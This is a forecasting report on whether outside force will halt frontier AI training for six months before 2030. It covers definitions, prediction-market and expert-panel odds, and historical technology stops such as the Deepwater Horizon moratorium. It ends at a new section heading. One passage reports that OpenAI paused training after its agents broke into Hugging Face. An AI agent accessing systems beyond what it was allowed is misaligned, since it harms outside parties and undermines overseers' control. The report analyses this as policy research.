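# Will frontier AI training be halted for six months or more by outside force before 2030?

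## What exactly would count as a forced halt?

Frontier AI training is the large-scale computing used to produce the most capable AI models of the time. A forced halt is a stop to that training that the developer did not choose and that lasts at least six months without a break. As of 4 December 2026, there was no public record of a government, court, protest movement or anything else forcing such a halt, although several companies had voluntarily paused or delayed training and one government order had taken models out of use.

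Any forecast of whether outside force will halt frontier AI training before 2030 depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as a halt. People use the word "pause" both for a six-week delay at one company, which has already happened, and for a worldwide ban that might last decades and would need the consent of rival states.

### What training is and who does it

The models in question are general-purpose, so a single one can write prose, program a computer and answer questions in chemistry. Developers build them in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model gains broad knowledge and general abilities by learning patterns from an enormous amount of data, usually taken from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says pretraining is often the stage that uses the most computing power, and cites a projection that for some models the computing for pretraining alone will cost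 more than $1 billion by 2027. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a pretraining run in 2024 used thousands of graphics processing units, the specialised chips on which these models run, for weeks or months.

Further rounds of training, called post-training, follow. Some use reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model towards higher scores. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although more computing power in pretraining still helps. "Frontier training" therefore has to cover both pretraining and post-training. A ban on pretraining alone would slow a developer down, perhaps a lot, but a developer that continued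 large reinforcement-learning runs would still be training at the frontier.

Few companies train frontier models. When the White House met the signatories of its AI accord in early December 2026, the companies present were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Nvidia mainly makes chips. Chinese developers are close behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

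Frontier training is also hard to hide, so a government that wanted to stop it would at least know where to find it. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that very few companies make the chips and that the facilities draw megawatts of power and are visible from space.

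### What a halt of training is not

Governments and companies restrain AI in several ways that leave training untouched, and news reports often run them together.

Deployment means making a trained model available for use, inside the company or to the public. A company can hold back a finished model and go on training the next one. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety, as Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. The delay was about long enough to count as a forced halt, but Anthropic chose it, and it applied to a release rather than to training. Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 also concerns releases. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the US government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier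 models before release. The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

A town or state that blocks a data centre takes away capacity the developer hoped to have later, but the developer can keep training in the data centres it already has. Export controls on chips similarly limit a foreign developer without forbidding it to train. They leave it with fewer or worse chips, which makes its training runs smaller or slower. Someone can favour chip controls and oppose a halt, as Amodei (2026) does in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the United States to maintain its export controls, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

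### Four tests

Four questions decide whether an event is a forced halt.

A forced halt must stop all of the developer's frontier training, meaning every pretraining or post-training run large enough to produce a model at or near the frontier. The developer may still do research on small models and sell existing models.

A halt counts as forced only if something outside the company causes it, whether a government, a court or organised protest. A voluntary pause does not count, whatever the company's motive and even if critics had demanded it. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to put off pretraining its next model until January is a voluntary pause.

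The halt must last at least six months without a break, counted from the day the compulsion starts. If a company had already paused voluntarily for two months when an order arrived, those two months would not count. If an appeal court lifted an order for three weeks and training resumed, the count would go back to zero.

How many developers does the stop bind? The answer does not settle whether a halt has happened, provided it binds at least one leading developer. It settles which of three events has happened:

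- A one-company halt binds at least one leading developer. "Leading" here means at the front in either the United States or China, so a halt that only touched Chinese companies could qualify.
- A national halt binds every frontier developer in the United States or every one in China.
- A worldwide halt binds the frontier developers of all the leading AI countries.

Every worldwide halt is also a national halt, and every national halt is also a one-company halt, so a worldwide halt can be no more likely than a national one, and a national halt no more likely than a one-company halt. The probabilities probably fall steeply from one company to the whole world, so a probability for "a pause" is close to useless unless it specifies which kind. One judge or agency acting against one company could in principle cause a one-company halt. A national halt requires a rule that also binds competitors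 who did nothing to provoke it. A worldwide halt requires governments that distrust each other to stop together and be able to check on each other. Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the technical, legal and institutional machinery for one has yet to be built.

Barnett and Scher's "Halt" is more demanding than any of the three. They mean a temporary global ban on both developing and deploying frontier systems, lasting until researchers have good reason to be confident that progress can resume without catastrophe. They think this might take decades. A six-month worldwide stop to training alone would be at most the first stage.

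### Where the six months come from

The six-month figure comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". Failing that, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Only the moratorium would have been a forced halt, because the main request was for a voluntary pause. The letter, which eventually had 31,810 signatories, did not ask for an end to AI research in general.

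The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) contain no calculation to support the choice of six months. The institute hoped that the companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely, and conceded that the policies it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That argument is less convincing now, because if Amodei is right about the American lead, a six-month halt in the United States alone would use up between half and all of it. He runs one of the companies that a halt would bind, so he has a stake in the question, but his estimate explains why he could describe a six-week delay as substantial.

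No pause followed. Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate one, and that his main aim had been to make it respectable to ask whether development should slow down. He blamed competition between the companies, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*. As the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute turned to regulation. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists registration of large computing resources, audits, and licences for deployment. After a year, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. By September 2025 the institute was demanding something larger, with no fixed term: a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

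The six-month threshold is a convention, but it is useful because it excludes the pauses companies have so far taken on their own and the short emergency orders a government might issue and withdraw.

### The dates

Because a halt must last at least six months, a deadline such as the end of 2029 could apply to either its start or its completion. Under the first reading, a halt that began by then would count even if it reached six months in 2030. Under the second, it would have to begin by about 1 July 2029. The corresponding date for a deadline at the end of 2026 was about 1 July 2026, and no halt was under way then.

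| Year-end | Latest start, if the halt need only have begun | Latest start, if it must have lasted six months | Time left for that start, from 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 31 December 2026 | about 1 July 2026 | none |
| 2027 | 31 December 2027 | about 1 July 2027 | about 7 months |
| 2028 | 31 December 2028 | about 1 July 2028 | about 19 months |
| 2029 | 31 December 2029 | about 1 July 2029 | about 31 months |
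| 2030 | 31 December 2030 | about 1 July 2030 | about 43 months |

From here on, the probability given for a year-end is the probability that a halt has lasted six months by that date, and "before 2030" means by the end of 2029. This can be checked on 31 December, whereas counting halts from their start date would mean waiting to see whether one that began in November lasted until May. This definition also makes the probability for the end of 2026 zero.

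This report uses three forecasting concepts to turn these windows into probabilities. A base rate, the starting point for a forecast, is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate that rate. A hazard rate is the chance that an event begins in a given year if it has not begun before.

If the annual hazard rate *h* stays constant, the chance that a halt begins within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. As an illustration, suppose *h* is 2% and covers only halts that go on to last six months. If the six months must be complete by the end of 2029, the halt has to begin within the next 31 months, and the chance is about 5.1%. If the halt only has to begin by then, the window is 37 months and the chance is 6.0%. For the end of 2027, the corresponding figures are 1.1% and 2.1%. Requiring the full six months makes little difference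 for the later years but roughly halves the 2027 figure, so two forecasters who seem to disagree about 2027 may be using different readings.

### Five borderline cases

If a company pauses training for six months and cites safety, but would have carried on had an official not privately threatened it, the pause is in substance a forced halt. We count it as one only once documents, testimony or a statement on the record establish the threat, and treat it as voluntary until then. This rule will undercount forced halts because some threats will stay secret. Something milder has already happened with a release. In July 2026 CNBC reported, in a story that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to its model GPT-5.6, while a White House official told CNBC that the government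 does not provide approvals for releases.

A licence that takes seven months to obtain is harder to classify. The case passes all four tests if the developer can do no frontier training until the licence arrives, even if no official calls it a halt. It fails the first test if the developer can continue its current frontier runs while it waits for permission to start a bigger one, because training has not stopped. Some advocates have something like this wait in mind. Tegmark has argued that agreed safety standards would "naturally cause the pause", because companies would have to wait until they met them. Amodei, who opposes a pause, wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept up, and a strict regulator could produce a seven-month wait under such a law. The licences that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023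 would not have halted training, because they covered only deployment.

An order to stop training one model usually doesn't count as a forced halt, because the company may be free to start training another of the same size immediately. The order counts only if it also bars the company from training any comparable successor.

A halt to large training runs counts even if small ones continue, because frontier training means the large runs. The 2023 letter made the same distinction. Small-scale work does reduce the effect of a halt. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that Anthropic's smaller internal research continues during its delay and will make up some of the lost time. The line between large and small runs is hard to set. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold in total computing power, which it considered a good proxy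 for how powerful a model would be. As more of the improvement comes after pretraining, a threshold that counted only pretraining would miss more and more of what it was meant to stop.

A power cut-off counts as a forced halt if a government orders the utility to disconnect the site to end the training, and the developer cannot move the work to another site within the six months. Sabotage by a foreign state, which Barnett and Scher treat as a separate scenario, counts on the same condition, because a government still stops the training, even if it is not the developer's own. A storm, a failed substation or a shortage of electricity can also idle a data centre for months, but that is not a forced halt, because no one has decided that training should stop.

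## What have forecasters and prediction markets said?

No forecaster, survey panel or prediction market has published a probability that frontier training will be forcibly halted for six months or more. The published forecasts cover related events, mostly companies pausing by choice or governments restricting a finished model, and few of the questions specify how long the pause or restriction must last.

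Most of the forecasts come from four websites. Metaculus combines volunteers' forecasts into one figure, with no money at stake. Manifold's users bet with a play currency called mana (Ṁ). Kalshi and Polymarket users bet real money on contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders read a price of 10 cents as a 10% probability. The other forecasts come from expert panels and workshops, whose organisers choose the participants and usually report the median answer.

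### Companies that pause by choice

The question with the longest record is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024). It opened in March 2024 and would resolve Yes if at least one of the three companies announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The combined forecast was 5% in October 2024. In January 2025 the median was 4% and the mean 6.7%, so a few forecasters were well above the rest. The forecast fell to 2.5% by mid-2025 and 0.1% by November.

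Manifold ran the same question for play money. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training* gives the full resolution rule. A pause of any length counted, so the question would have resolved Yes if a company had stopped its large runs for a weekend and cited safety.

Kalshi's contract is looser still. Under *AIPAUSE*, it pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses the training or development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The version that runs to the end of 2026 stood at 10% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Five days later, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed it at 13%. These probabilities are low, given that one abandoned experiment could in principle meet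 the terms.

Prediction market prices rose after the summer's accidents. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic decided in November to delay its next pretraining run.

Metaculus forecasters also considered whether a discovery about a model might trigger a pause in training. On Metaculus' *LLM training paused for dangerous capability?*, 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance of a pause if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, surviving and copying itself without human help) before 2025, and a 1% chance if none did. No model passed, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. It resolved the second as No.

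By the end of 2025, joint restraint by AI labs looked about as unlikely. In November, the 59 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) gave a 0.5% chance that labs would jointly promise before 2026 to constrain capabilities. An expert workshop in May 2023 had given a similar promise a 50% chance. The workshop allowed one more year and also counted promises about deployment, but these differences hardly explain so large a gap.

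### Governments that restrict models

The best evidence on government action comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in past forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. Several other questions in the survey were conditional on fast or slow AI progress, but the institute reports these medians without such a condition.

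Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and powers under the European Union's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late one argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of state action. If they are right, a forced halt is also less likely.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the order, because both models were already public. By early July, Polymarket traders gave a 31% chance that the government would remove public access to another Anthropic model during 2026, according to Orrery's *The market moved*.

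A government willing to stop training would probably be willing to block a release first, since blocking a release burdens the developer less and requires less monitoring. The panel's 50% by 2030 is therefore a rough ceiling on the chance that one of these governments forces a halt by then. The ceiling is only rough because the June order showed that a government can act drastically without meeting the question's terms, and because the question doesn't cover the Chinese government or the courts.

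Metaculus forecasters were more doubtful in October 2025, giving a 10% chance that the US government would have a formal veto over frontier deployment before 2028 and a 25% chance of a federal requirement for safety checks before 20 January 2029. In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance of a government takeover of an AI company or project before 2029. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 workshop, six forecasters and five policy experts gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. They defined such a project as one where the government decides when training starts and stops. Either a takeover or a government-led project would give officials the power to stop training, though they might well use it to train faster.

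One prediction market bore indirectly on whether a single company's training would be halted. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the March edition of *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, reported a 28% chance that the designation would stick. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had described it as barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts and own data centres where Anthropic trains its models, and the column argued that Anthropic could not have remained a frontier developer without them. Anthropic read the designation as covering only work done under military contracts. Lawyers who commented mostly agreed with that reading, so very little of the 28% can be counted as a chance of a halt.

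Legislation received the lowest probability. The consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance of a federal law substantively regulating AI before 2026, but Congress had less than four weeks left to pass one when that forecast was made.

*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarises a survey of the people who would carry out a halt. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey from 30 April to 15 July 2026. More than half of the respondents put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at or above the level they considered acceptable. The summary contains no forecast of a pause or a halt.

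### Limits on training and international bans

Few forecasts directly address rules on AI training. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports median forecasts from a May 2023 workshop, where five or six people answered each question. The median probability was 15% for limits on computing capacity by 2027, and 16% for a treaty by 2030 under which the United States and China would show each other their large training runs.

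Workshop participants also put the chance of US limits on training by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first and 10% if it did not. To count as one, a disaster only had to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Participants thought there was an 80% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a much worse AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that it happens by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about 16% by 2031. This is a crude estimate, but it suggests that most panellists do not expect an event of that size to force a government to act before 2030.

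The closest match to a worldwide halt is Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* by the end of 2033, which stood at 23% in March 2026, when nine people had traded. It resolves Yes if the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all adopt a binding and enforced moratorium, or if some of them adopt one and commit to enforcing it against the rest. The moratorium can be any length, and a strict cap on computing power would also qualify, even if companies kept training below it. If the risk is spread evenly from March 2026, the forecast implies a hazard rate of about 3.3% a year, or a probability of about 8% over the 31 months to the end of 2029.

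An older Manifold market, *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, resolved No in January 2025. A permit requirement would have been enough for it to resolve Yes.

| Event | Source, date and size | Probability | Outcome by 4 December 2026 | Difference from a forced halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a safety pause of all runs above a certain size, before 2026 | Metaculus: October 2024 (82 forecasters), January 2025 (81), mid-2025 (85), November 2025 | 5%, 4%, 2.5%, 0.1% | No such announcement on record | Voluntary, any length |
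| The same | Manifold, fewer than 60 traders | 4% and 12% at different times | The same | The same |
| Language-model training paused for a dangerous capability | Metaculus, 28 forecasters | 3% if a model passed the replication test, 1% if not | First annulled, second No | No outside force required |
| Three or more labs jointly promise to constrain capabilities, before 2026 | Metaculus, November 2025, 59 forecasters | 0.5% | Deadline passed | A promise, not a stop |
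| xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses any AI training, development or research for safety, before 2027 | ClearMarket and Solflare for Kalshi, 3 and 8 June 2026 | 10%, 13% | OpenAI's August pause appears to qualify | Voluntary, any length, any model |
| A major technology company pauses or limits AI development for safety, before 2027 | Manifold, 3 traders, Ṁ120 | 25% | OpenAI's August pause appears to qualify | A delayed product counts |
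| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October 2026 | 24/7 Wall St. for Polymarket, 10 October 2026 | 40% | Anthropic's delay came in November | No outside force required |
| US government removes public access to another Anthropic model in 2026 | Orrery for Polymarket, early July 2026, $10,400 traded | 31% | Open | Deployment only |
| US, UK or EU restricts an initial public release on safety grounds | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026, expert median | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | Open; the June order did not count | Deployment only |
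| US government has a formal veto on frontier deployment, before 2028 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 10% | Open | A power over deployment |
| US mandates safety checks for AI models, before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 25% | Open | Training can continue |
| US government takes control of an AI company or project, before 2029 | Metaculus, November 2025, 82 forecasters | 20% | Open | Training can continue |
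| US-led project builds the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold | *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, 2025, 11 participants | 34% | Open | A power to stop, not a stop |
| US commits to legal restrictions on large training runs, by 1 January 2025 | Manifold, 80 traders, Ṁ22,000 | Closed | No | A permit rule counts |
| Federal law substantively regulates AI, before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | 1% | Deadline passed | Most such laws would leave training alone |
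| Limits on computing capacity, by 2027 | Aldred, May 2023, about 5 or 6 participants | 15% | None on record | Training can continue under a cap |
| Required reporting of large training runs, by 2026 | Aldred, the same workshop | 15% | Ordered in October 2023 | Reporting only |
| US–China treaty on transparency of large runs, by 2030 | Aldred, the same workshop | 16% | Open | Transparency only |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI development, by the end of 2033 | Manifold, March 2026, 9 traders, Ṁ3,300 | 23% | Open | No minimum length; a strict cap counts |

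### A forecast that was right until the deadline

Forecasters gave a low probability on the Metaculus question about company pauses, and no pause occurred before 2026, but this is weak evidence of skill. A No is only about 1.08 times as likely if the true chance was 2.5% than if it was 10%, so the outcome barely distinguishes a good forecast from one that was four times too low.

Forecasts of 5% with a little over fourteen months to go, 4% with nearly a year and 2.5% with six months all imply an annual hazard rate of 4% to 5%, so the number fell mostly because the window shrank. Opinion hardly moved until the last months. If forecasters had carried the same rate into 2026, they would have given a pause by 19 August about a 3% chance. On that day Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath*, reported that OpenAI had paused training after its agents broke into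 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It's arguable whether OpenAI's pause covered "all" runs above a certain size. Anthropic's November delay, which exempts only smaller research, fits the question's wording better.

About eleven weeks before the OpenAI pause, Kalshi's traders had much more recent information and a question whose terms were far easier to meet, but they still gave it only a 10% to 13% chance. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so neither case proves that the forecasters were wrong. But both suggest that forecasters adjust their estimates of a pause in response to accidents that have already happened, and a forced halt would probably also follow some event whose timing no one had predicted.

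The 2023 workshop's participants were more clearly wrong about government, giving a 15% chance that reporting of large training runs would be required by 2026. Five months later, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report runs above a set amount of computing power. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. An executive order can come much sooner than forecasters expect, but one that halted training could also be revoked before the halt had lasted six months.

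### Thin trading, vague terms and slow money

By 3 June 2026 traders had put about $5,000 into Kalshi's pause market, including $4 in the previous 24 hours, according to ClearMarket. Longterm Wiki had given a volume of about $27,000 in February, so the two sites may measure different things. Both totals are far below the $6 million that Polymarket traders had staked on the date of Anthropic's stock-market listing by 28 October, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. With so little to win, few people bother to correct a wrong price. Traders make mistakes even in the busier AI markets. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025) describes a trader who made $10,000 in a few hours because others had misread a public ranking of models.

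When a market's terms are vague, traders have to predict how it will be resolved as well as what will happen. Kalshi's contract terms list the four companies and the *New York Times* as sources, while the trading page names only the newspaper. Longterm Wiki notes that the market therefore comes close to a bet on whether the *Times* will publish a certain kind of article. Larger markets have had similar problems. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch in the United States by the end of 2025, then disagreed about whether a quiet opening to a few testers counted. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that in June 2026 Polymarket added a condition to its market on the release of Claude Mythos shortly after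 a related model came out, which angered traders who had bet on other dates. The January 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, though, judges that the platforms have handled disputes about as well as they could. A market on forced halts would be harder to settle than any of these, since someone would have to decide whether a company had stopped because of a private threat.

Long waits for a payout also distort low prices. Suppose a contract on a halt by the end of 2029 trades at 10 cents in December 2026, and a trader is certain that no halt will come. Betting against it costs 90 cents and returns $1 after 37 months, or about 3.5% a year. If a safe bond pays 4% and the exchange pays no interest on the stake, the trader does better with the bond, so the price can stay at 10 cents even if nobody thinks the chance is that high. This doesn't explain Kalshi's 10% in June, because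 a winning bet against a pause would have returned 11% in seven months.

People may also trade to change what others believe. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) relays researchers' warnings that governments, advocacy groups and large traders could use their positions to create a story about what is coming. A small amount of money can move the price in a thin market, and the price can spread quickly. Polymarket's 40% became an investment headline on the day the company posted it. Faster, Please!'s *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, a July 2026 newsletter by a self-described sceptic of government action on AI, also treats market prices as a possible sign of a slowdown.

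Panels avoid the problems that money creates in prediction markets, but the panellists disagree widely. Aldred warned readers not to treat the 2023 medians as fully authoritative. Participants in the 2025 workshop on government-led AI spent three hours on a single question, and their estimate of 34% had a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

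## How often have governments stopped a technology for six months?

No published forecast directly covers a forced halt, so this section estimates a base rate from other technologies. Governments have stopped several of them, some for years. Using these cases avoids relying on thinly traded markets, but the result depends on which ones count as similar to AI training. The estimated chance that a serious accident leads to a six-month stop ranges from under 1% to 25%, depending on the cases chosen.

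### Ten stops

The dates for drilling and the Boeing 737 MAX in the table below come from official documents and legal scholarship. The other dates are widely reported, and are rounded where no single order began or ended the stop.

| Stop | Trigger | Who ordered it | Instrument | Days from trigger to order | Length | Share of the activity stopped | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
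| Recombinant DNA (gene splicing), 1974–76 | Scientists' warnings, no accident | Nobody; leading biologists asked colleagues to stop | Published letter | No trigger date | 7 months, and up to 23 for some work | A few classes of experiment | A conference, then federal guidelines |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | A planned Harvard laboratory, no accident | City council | Council vote | No trigger date | About 7 months | Riskier gene-splicing experiments in one city | A city safety ordinance |
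| US reactor licensing, 1979–80 | Three Mile Island accident | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Pause in issuing licences | No single order | About 11 months | New operating licences; most running reactors continued | New safety requirements |
| US deepwater drilling, 2010 | Deepwater Horizon blowout | Interior Department | Two suspension orders | 38 | 25 days, then 92 days | New deepwater wells; existing production continued | A court, then new safety rules |
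| Japan's reactors, 2011–15 | Fukushima accident | National and local governments, later a new regulator | Requests to shut down, then no permission to restart | No single order | Nearly 2 years with no reactor running | All reactors | The regulator approved restarts |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Two battery failures | Federal Aviation Administration | Airworthiness directive | 9, from the first failure | About 3 months | All US flights of the model | Modified batteries |
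| US gain-of-function research (making viruses more dangerous), 2014–17 | Lapses with anthrax and smallpox in federal laboratories | White House and health department | Funding pause | About 120 | 38 months | Some federally funded virus experiments | A new review procedure |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Second of two fatal crashes | Federal Aviation Administration | Emergency order | 3 | 616 days | All US flights of the model | New software and pilot training |
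| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data leak at OpenAI | Data protection authority | Emergency order under privacy law | 10 | About 4 weeks | One service in one country | Changes to the service |
| Cruise driverless taxis, 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | California's motor vehicle department | Permit suspension | 22 | More than 6 months | One company's driverless cars in one state | General Motors gave up the business |

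Seven of the ten lasted six months or more, but most of those left private companies free to keep developing the technology. In 1974, biologists gave up certain experiments because their colleagues asked them to. Binding federal guidelines later prohibited some experiments, including the cloning of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The gain-of-function pause withheld federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could have carried on. After Three Mile Island, utilities could keep building the reactors they had started but could not get licences to run them. Boeing kept assembling 737 MAXs for about ten months after the grounding.

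Three of the stops did prevent new development work by organisations that wanted to continue. The Interior Department stopped companies from drilling new wells, but for no more than 92 days at a time. Cambridge stopped experiments at its universities for about seven months, but only within the city limits. California's suspension of Cruise lasted more than six months, but it applied to one company in one state and still let Cruise test its cars with a driver on board. In none of the ten cases did a national government force private developers to stop all new development for six months, so any base rate above zero comes from looser analogies.

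Italy's order is the only one against a company that trains frontier models. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, citing the leak, the lack of an age check and doubts about OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age question. An agency can evidently use an existing law to act against an AI company within days, but this stop was short because its conditions were easy to meet. Like the US directive of June 2026, the order removed a finished product from use, and OpenAI continued training elsewhere.

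### Drilling: a six-month ban that lasted four and a half

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed eleven of its crew. President Barack Obama gave the Interior Department thirty days to review drilling safety. On 28 May, the day after the department published its review, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months.

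The order halted work on 33 permitted wells, and the department stopped considering permits for new ones. Existing production was exempt, so about 3,600 structures in the Gulf, which supplied 31% of US output, continued to pump oil. Salazar needed no new law because the offshore leasing statute already allowed suspensions where there was a threat of "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm". He could stop risky new drilling quickly and at little immediate cost to petrol buyers.

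The firms that served the rigs bore the cost. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels, sued on 7 June, and shipyards and other vessel owners joined the suit. To win a preliminary injunction, they had to show that they would probably win the case, that they faced irreparable injury in the meantime, that this injury outweighed any harm to the government, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Judge Martin Feldman granted the injunction on 22 June.

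His ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), focuses on how the department reached its decision. The safety report stated that experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed its recommendations. Five of those experts, and three others, publicly objected that they had never agreed to a blanket six-month ban. The draft they saw had proposed a pause only for exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the department's ban began at 500 feet. The report also did not explain how long the new safety measures would take to install, which might have justified six months. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law interrupts dangerous systems, adds that the judge faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had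 failed.

An appeal court refused to restore the ban, so Salazar withdrew it. On 12 July, twenty days after the injunction, he issued another, supported by more evidence. The second suspension was to last until 30 November at the latest, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010). Feldman held the department in contempt, but the appeal court reversed him in November 2012 because the injunction had covered only the first ban, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2012).

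Politics probably mattered more. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana blocked the confirmation of Obama's budget director to protest the suspension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010). Salazar ended the ban on 12 October, seven weeks early. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010) attributes the decision to better safety rules and improved equipment for containing a blowout. It also notes that BP had permanently sealed the leaking well on 19 September. Companies could resume drilling once their chief executives had certified compliance, they had shown they could contain a blowout, and inspectors had visited.

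The two orders spanned 137 days, including a twenty-day gap. The count restarts whenever an order lapses, so the longest stop was 92 days, about half of what a forced halt requires. Activity did not recover as soon as the orders ended. Even in shallow water, which the ban did not cover, the department issued only 12 permits in the six months after the blowout, compared with about 12 a month before it. Perez cites research estimating that deepwater permits fell by about 71% and that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. A four-month ban on AI training could likewise become a forced halt if companies then had to wait another two months for permission to train at all.

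### The 737 MAX: a ban with no end date

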